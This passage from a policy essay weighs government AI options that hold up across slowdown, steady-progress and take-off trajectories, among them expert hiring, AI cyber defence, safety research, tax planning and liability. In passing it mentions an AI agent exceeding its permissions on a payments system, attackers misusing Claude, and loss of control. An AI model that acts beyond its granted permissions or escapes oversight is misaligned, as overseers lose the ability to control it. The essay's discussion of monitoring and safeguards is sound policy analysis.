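The evaluators rejected about half the options, but CFG says it favoured politically feasible ones, so some may have been rejected because they were unpopular rather than because they failed in a scenario. None of the twenty published robustness summaries describes a future in which the option does harm. The evaluators considered resource demands as part of difficulty but did not compare each option with other uses of the same money, so an option could be useful in all five futures and still be poor value for money.

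CFG's ratings are also inconsistent. Its individual scorecards and its conclusion each list six "very urgent" options, but only four appear on both lists. The scorecards also include expert hiring and research to make models harder to misuse, while the conclusion includes simpler digital regulation and semiconductor leverage instead.

In the exercise, seven informed people, using their own scenarios, found these options useful. Scores from people who disagree about the future of AI would be stronger evidence.

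### What two opposing camps agreed on

Something close to that happened in November 2025, when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with three of the AI 2027 forecasters, including Kokotajlo and Lifland. The researcher Nicholas Carlini brought them together and wrote the first draft. The essay grew out of a two-day workshop where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none.

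Five of the eleven areas of agreement are expectations about AI. The other six concern what to do:

- Fund research on alignment (making AI behave as people intend), but do not rely on it as the last line of defence.
- Give current AI systems no autonomous control over critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decision-making.
- Require developers to disclose their safety measures, have independent auditors check them, and protect whistleblowers.
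- Build expertise inside government to track AI.
- Encourage the spread of AI through the economy, though not as fast as possible everywhere.
- Watch for rapid AI progress in secret, which could be catastrophic.

The recommendations have held up better than the forecasts. All the co-authors thought that "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do at least as well as they can, would probably not arrive before 2029. The three forecasters' median dates were 2030, 2033 and 2035. A year later, Lifland and colleagues gave roughly even odds of something similar before 2028. Yet none of the six recommendations needs to change, and the one about secrecy matters more now that companies are holding back their strongest models.

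This is a small test of robustness, and it covers only one direction. If AI progress had stalled in 2026, the warning about secret progress would look less useful, but the audits and expertise would still have helped governments manage the AI they had.

Broad recommendations are also easier to agree on than specific ones. In its work on scenario scrutiny, the AI Futures Project uses the term "applause lights" for proposals that mostly appeal to values nobody opposes. A call for transparency risks becoming one unless it specifies what companies must publish, who will read it and what happens if the contents are alarming.

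The two camps would probably also fund the same things in different amounts, because they still disagree about how long controls other than alignment will work. The AI Futures Project expects a loop of AI self-improvement to begin within two to ten years, and considers this its biggest disagreement with the pair.

### Hiring experts

CFG wants governments to hire people with recent industry experience at close to industry pay, without the usual months of procedure, and put them in units with real authority. Officials who lack such colleagues struggle to ask outside advisers the right questions or judge conflicting answers. As a warning, CFG cites a Dutch advisory council that spent three and a half years on a 500-page AI report. By CFG's account, the report never mentions large language models.

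This option also has support well outside CFG's staff. Sarma and colleagues include technical expertise among the investments that make sense whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, lists it first among three priorities. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, warns that expertise in advanced AI remains concentrated in a handful of companies (CNAS 2025).

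If AI progress slowed, a government that had hired 50 specialists at €200,000 each would have little to regret. It would be spending €10 million a year, and the specialists could still stop departments from buying bad software. They would be more valuable if progress continued. In a take-off, they would help only if companies let them examine the strongest systems and ministers let them act on what they found.

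Timing is the main weakness. CFG says security clearance can take six to 18 months for recruits from industry, long enough for AI to change a great deal. Governments also need safeguards against experts favouring their former employers, and a long cooling-off period would delay hiring further. Even so, if governments start early, this option comes closer than any other on CFG's list to holding up in every future.

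### AI-powered cyber defence

Attackers don't have to follow procurement rules or data protection law, so they can adopt new AI faster than defenders. CFG therefore wants AI to look for unusual activity, repair flaws and respond to attacks across government networks and critical infrastructure. It cites an espionage campaign Anthropic uncovered in September 2025, in which attackers had used Claude to break into several major targets.

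Better defence is needed on all three trajectories. In a slowdown, cheap open-weight models still help criminals, and if progress continues or takes off, attacks get faster and harder to stop. The right choice of defensive system depends more on the trajectory. CFG recommends full European control for the most sensitive uses, adapted allied or open models for moderate risks, and ordinary commercial products for routine work. A fully European system would be safe from a foreign order like the one in June 2026, but it might be much weaker than the attackers' AI.

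This option also conflicts with the joint essay. A defence that needs a person to approve each response may be too slow, but one that acts without approval has some autonomous control over critical systems. A workable compromise is to let the software take small, reversible steps, such as disconnecting one laptop, and require a person to approve bigger ones, such as shutting down a hospital network. This works less well as attacks speed up, because the bigger decisions also become urgent.

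CFG adds that specialists should regularly attack the defensive system in tests, because the system is itself a valuable target. Governments should adopt AI for cyber defence on any trajectory, but keep reviewing the AI's permissions.

### Safety research

CFG wants more public money for understanding how models work, controlling them, and designing safeguards that remain effective after someone modifies a model. It cites an estimate that only 2% of AI research concerns safety. That figure suggests safety research is neglected, but it does not show what a larger share would achieve.

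In a slowdown, better safeguards would make open-weight models harder to misuse. If progress continued, research could improve the monitors that help people supervise agents. Such research would matter most in a take-off, but only if it produced results before the take-off began. Sarma and colleagues warn that, on the shortest credible timelines, many preparations will not be ready in time. A funder could respond by paying for both long-term research and quick work, such as testing whether existing monitors catch planted errors.

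CFG notes that safety research often brings competitive advantages and treats this as a benefit. In an arms race it could also be a drawback, because armed forces would be more willing to deploy a more reliable system. This drawback probably would not outweigh the benefits, but CFG's robustness summary leaves it out. Safety research is worth funding on every trajectory, as long as governments don't weaken other controls because they expect the research to succeed.

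### Protecting the tax base

Governments tax labour heavily, so automation can reduce their revenue even while the economy grows. Suppose a European company spends €40,000 a year on a call-centre worker, of which €14,000 goes to the state in taxes and social contributions. The company replaces the worker with an American voice agent that costs €10,000. Its profit rises by €30,000, and at a 25% tax rate the state collects €7,500 of that. The state loses €6,500 a year, before paying any unemployment benefit, and the American supplier's profit is probably taxable elsewhere. If the worker finds a similar job, the state collects more than it did before.

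CFG considers this problem critical in a take-off and less urgent if progress levels off. Addressing it is one of the few options that CFG rates as both politically difficult and hard to carry out. CFG proposes only that governments develop plans, and every obvious remedy has a drawback. Higher corporate taxes might drive companies away, a tax on AI could slow its adoption, and rules that protect jobs could make European firms less competitive.

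Tax planning holds up across trajectories because it costs little and a finance ministry will think more clearly before a crisis than during one, but no particular tax holds up across all of them. A heavy AI tax in 2027 would look like a mistake if progress slowed. If progress accelerated sharply, a government with no plan could have millions of new claimants and too little income to support them. A ministry could draft several options now and decide which employment figures would lead it to bring them before parliament.

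### When to act

Sarma and colleagues examine the common argument that governments should prepare early because doing too little would be worse than doing too much. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, the damage could be severe. If it arrives in 2050, governments that prepared will have paid early for testing facilities and skilled staff that were useful anyway.

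The case against precaution is that money spent on speculative dangers can't address present ones. Hasty rules may favour large companies that can afford to comply, hold back open-source developers and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions they prevent. Taken to extremes, the argument for precaution could also justify almost any measure, because a possible catastrophe outweighs nearly any drawback. Without choosing a side, Sarma and colleagues recommend starting with actions that help in many futures and being explicit about policies that make sense only on a particular timeline.

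Their advice on timing covers innovation as well as security and jobs, and includes the preparation that each area needs.

| Area | When to act | What must happen beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When a system demonstrates a dangerous ability | Officials need access to systems before release, and should assume the shorter plausible timelines |
| Innovation and competitiveness | Continuously, whatever the forecasts | Research, training and construction take years |
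| Jobs and education | When employment, wages or productivity change | Income support and retraining systems must already exist |

The advice on innovation is the least convincing. Steady funding makes sense for research and training, since a university can't rebuild a department every time forecasts change. It makes less sense for data centres, which can stand partly empty if demand is lower than expected, as the Canadian example shows.

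Sarma and colleagues suggest two events that should make governments reconsider plans based on longer timelines: AI that can complete software projects of several weeks by itself, and AI that has substantially automated more than half of AI research. The first is close, since one more doubling would take the time horizon of the best public models to about two working weeks, though only at a 50% success rate.

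But they also warn against "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks designed to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Experts disagree about what milestones mean, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. For most policies, a trigger should therefore force a review by a fixed date. An automatic response still makes sense if it is urgent, reversible and causes little disruption, such as suspending an agent's access to a payments system after it exceeds its permissions.

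### No-regret steps

*Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six possible American strategies and ends with several "no-regret steps" as initial foundations. The phrase usually means steps that are useful and cheap enough that nobody would much regret taking them. Very few steps are no-regret in the literal sense of being the best choice in every future.

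Mazarr's later work suggests possible first steps. RAND's *AI could determine national fates and reshuffle the deck of global power* lists five: build AI competence in the public sector, spread AI skills through society, improve the information environment, reform bureaucracy while adopting AI, and support uses that widen opportunity. In a podcast interview with RAND (2026), Mazarr gave first priority to public understanding and to a dialogue between government and companies that includes official checks on models before release.

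Even these steps can go wrong. Mazarr describes students resisting when Californian universities tried, in effect, to make AI use compulsory. Mazarr therefore favours experiments over final answers, though there is less time for them than Britain had in the Industrial Revolution, when it spent decades on reform.

### Four choices that depend on the trajectory

Some popular policies work well only if AI develops in a particular way.

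| Choice | Works best when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining as the main answer to job loss | AI changes jobs slowly and new ones appear | AI can soon do the new jobs too |
| Mandatory sign-off on every decision | Decisions are few and easy to understand | They are too many or too hard to judge |
| A large bet on a national model | Progress slows and the country can catch up | The cost of keeping up rises every year |
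| Liability as the only safeguard | Victims can trace harm to a company that can pay | The harm is hidden, enormous or faster than the courts |

*Retraining* pays off only if the new job lasts long enough to recover the cost. Suppose a former call-centre worker spends €30,000 in fees and lost wages on a one-year course, then earns €10,000 a year more than before. The worker breaks even after three years in the new job, so the government is betting that AI won't replace the worker within four years of the start of the course. That is a reasonable bet in a slowdown, and for some occupations if progress continues. In a take-off it would fail for almost any office job. Sarma and colleagues accept that comparable jobs may not appear soon enough to help. Governments should keep retraining in the plan, but pair it with income support that does not depend on finding another job.

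*Mandatory sign-off* suits rare, serious decisions that allow time for thought, such as a minister's decision on whether to close a hospital. A caseworker can't study 9,000 recommendations a day, so a government could keep the duty for rare decisions and use outcome duties for the rest. In a take-off, sign-off becomes doubtful even for rare decisions, because the person signing may not understand what they are approving. It would still give someone the power to refuse, which is a reason to keep it.

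*A national model* is easiest to justify in a slowdown, because the leading developers stop pulling further ahead, though a free open-weight model might then do just as well. CFG reports that the cost of training leading models has grown by a factor of 2.4 each year since 2016, and that at this rate the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Three more years of this growth would raise the cost to nearly $14 billion, and a country that had budgeted for only one model would soon have an outdated one.

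CFG thinks Europe is unlikely to match the leading American and Chinese developers. Its proposed CERN for AI would focus on trustworthy AI and safety but would still need frontier-scale computing power. This makes it the most expensive kind of option on the list, which doesn't compare costs. CFG's proposed "Special Compute Zones" carry less risk. Governments would speed up data-centre permits, which can take more than four years, and private companies would decide whether to build, so the public would lose little if demand never came.

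A country can also specialise. Brookings' *What national AI plans get wrong and how to fix them* notes that Estonia is strong in digital government and health, and Japan in robotics, and treats such differences as a basis for strategy. The chapter *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that countries should manage their dependence on others wisely rather than try to escape it. This advice is sound on most trajectories, but in a take-off a specialised country might have little to bargain with if AI could quickly reproduce its speciality.

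*Liability* gives companies a reason to prevent harm that they would have to pay for. It works reasonably well when a faulty product injures a customer, but less well when a claimant never learns that an AI agent wrongly refused their claim. It fails when the harm exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a company worth €2 billion has a 1% chance of causing €50 billion of damage. The expected damage is €500 million, but the company can lose only €2 billion, so its own expected loss is €20 million. It has no financial reason to buy a €100 million safeguard, even one that would remove the risk entirely.

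Compulsory insurance would help with the shortfall but not with speed. The AI Futures Project points out that liability works only if the people who enforce it are still around. A lawsuit after a loss of control would come too late. Liability is useful as part of a package on slower trajectories, but a government that relies on it alone is assuming there will be no take-off.

### The objection that robust options are merely good administration

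Many robust options would be sensible even without advanced AI. Half of CFG's twenty options reach beyond AI, and Draghi had already argued for deeper European capital markets to make the economy more competitive. A sceptic could reasonably say that governments learn little about AI from such a list.

A planner can check whether AI adds anything to the case for a policy by asking whether the government would take the same step, at the same size and speed, if AI were not a concern. AI adds little to the case for the capital markets proposal. It adds more to the case for expert hiring, because few civil services would otherwise pay close to industry salaries and recruit within weeks. Measures that are simply good administration also have to compete for money, and AI may change which of them come first.

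In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects accidents with AI to become a normal part of life and argues that countries should compete on net benefit, meaning what remains after subtracting losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that adopts AI later but manages it better could overtake one that started first.

The size of accident losses greatly affects how long a late starter takes to catch up, as an invented example shows. Country A starts three years before Country B, gains 100 points a year from AI and loses 40 to accidents, for a net 60. Country B gains 80 and loses 10, for a net 70. A is 180 points ahead when B starts, and B needs 18 years to catch up. If accidents are much worse, so that A loses 70 a year and B loses 20, A's net gain falls to 30 and B's to 60. A is then 90 points ahead when B starts, and B catches up in three years.

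This supports Jackson's claim that resilience becomes more valuable as the risks get worse. It also shows that a well-run country may wait a long time to benefit if accidents are mild. Even then, resilience is worthwhile if it costs less than the losses it prevents.

### The objection that only drastic measures matter in the fastest scenario

If AI soon outperforms experts at virtually everything, better hiring procedures may look trivial. A government might need to halt a training run, negotiate an international pause or support millions of people who have lost their jobs. These measures are specific, expensive and unnecessary if AI progress slows, so a method that favours policies that perform well in every scenario tends to reject them. CFG acknowledges that its method may leave out important options because they suit only one scenario.

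Chorev and Predd (2025) argue in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that security leaders should plan for hard cases whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about AI progress. They say some steps that now seem unnecessary will look obvious in hindsight. That is a good reason to plan for such steps, but not to carry them all out immediately, because others will look absurd.

Preparing an emergency measure usually costs far less than using it. Suppose the government in the first example adds emergency powers to its outcome duties. Drafting the law and training staff lowers the score by half a point in every future, and having the powers ready adds four points in a take-off. The scores become 5.5, 6.5 and 8.5. The preparation raises expected value if a take-off is more than 12.5% likely (0.5 ÷ 4). Its maximum regret is 2.5, compared with 3.5 for outcome duties alone now that the best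 score in a take-off is 8.5.

The AI Futures Project found an example while writing a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development. Each country would need to check that the other had stopped, and much of the technology for that did not exist, so the group added an earlier crash programme to the scenario to develop it. CFG includes similar verification technology among its twenty options. A government could fund this research without deciding whether it wants a pause.

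Resilience can also help in the fastest scenario. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the Cold War and proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient to deter AI-fuelled conflict without disrupting American progress. This addresses the danger that a state will act rashly because it believes whoever gets AGI first will dominate everyone else.

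The objection is strongest when time is short. If a take-off comes in 2027, a verification programme that takes three years will not be ready in time, and neither will most new laws. Sarma and colleagues conclude that governments should begin immediately and prioritise actions they can carry out quickly. For a take-off that soon, those are mostly measures that ministers can order under existing powers.
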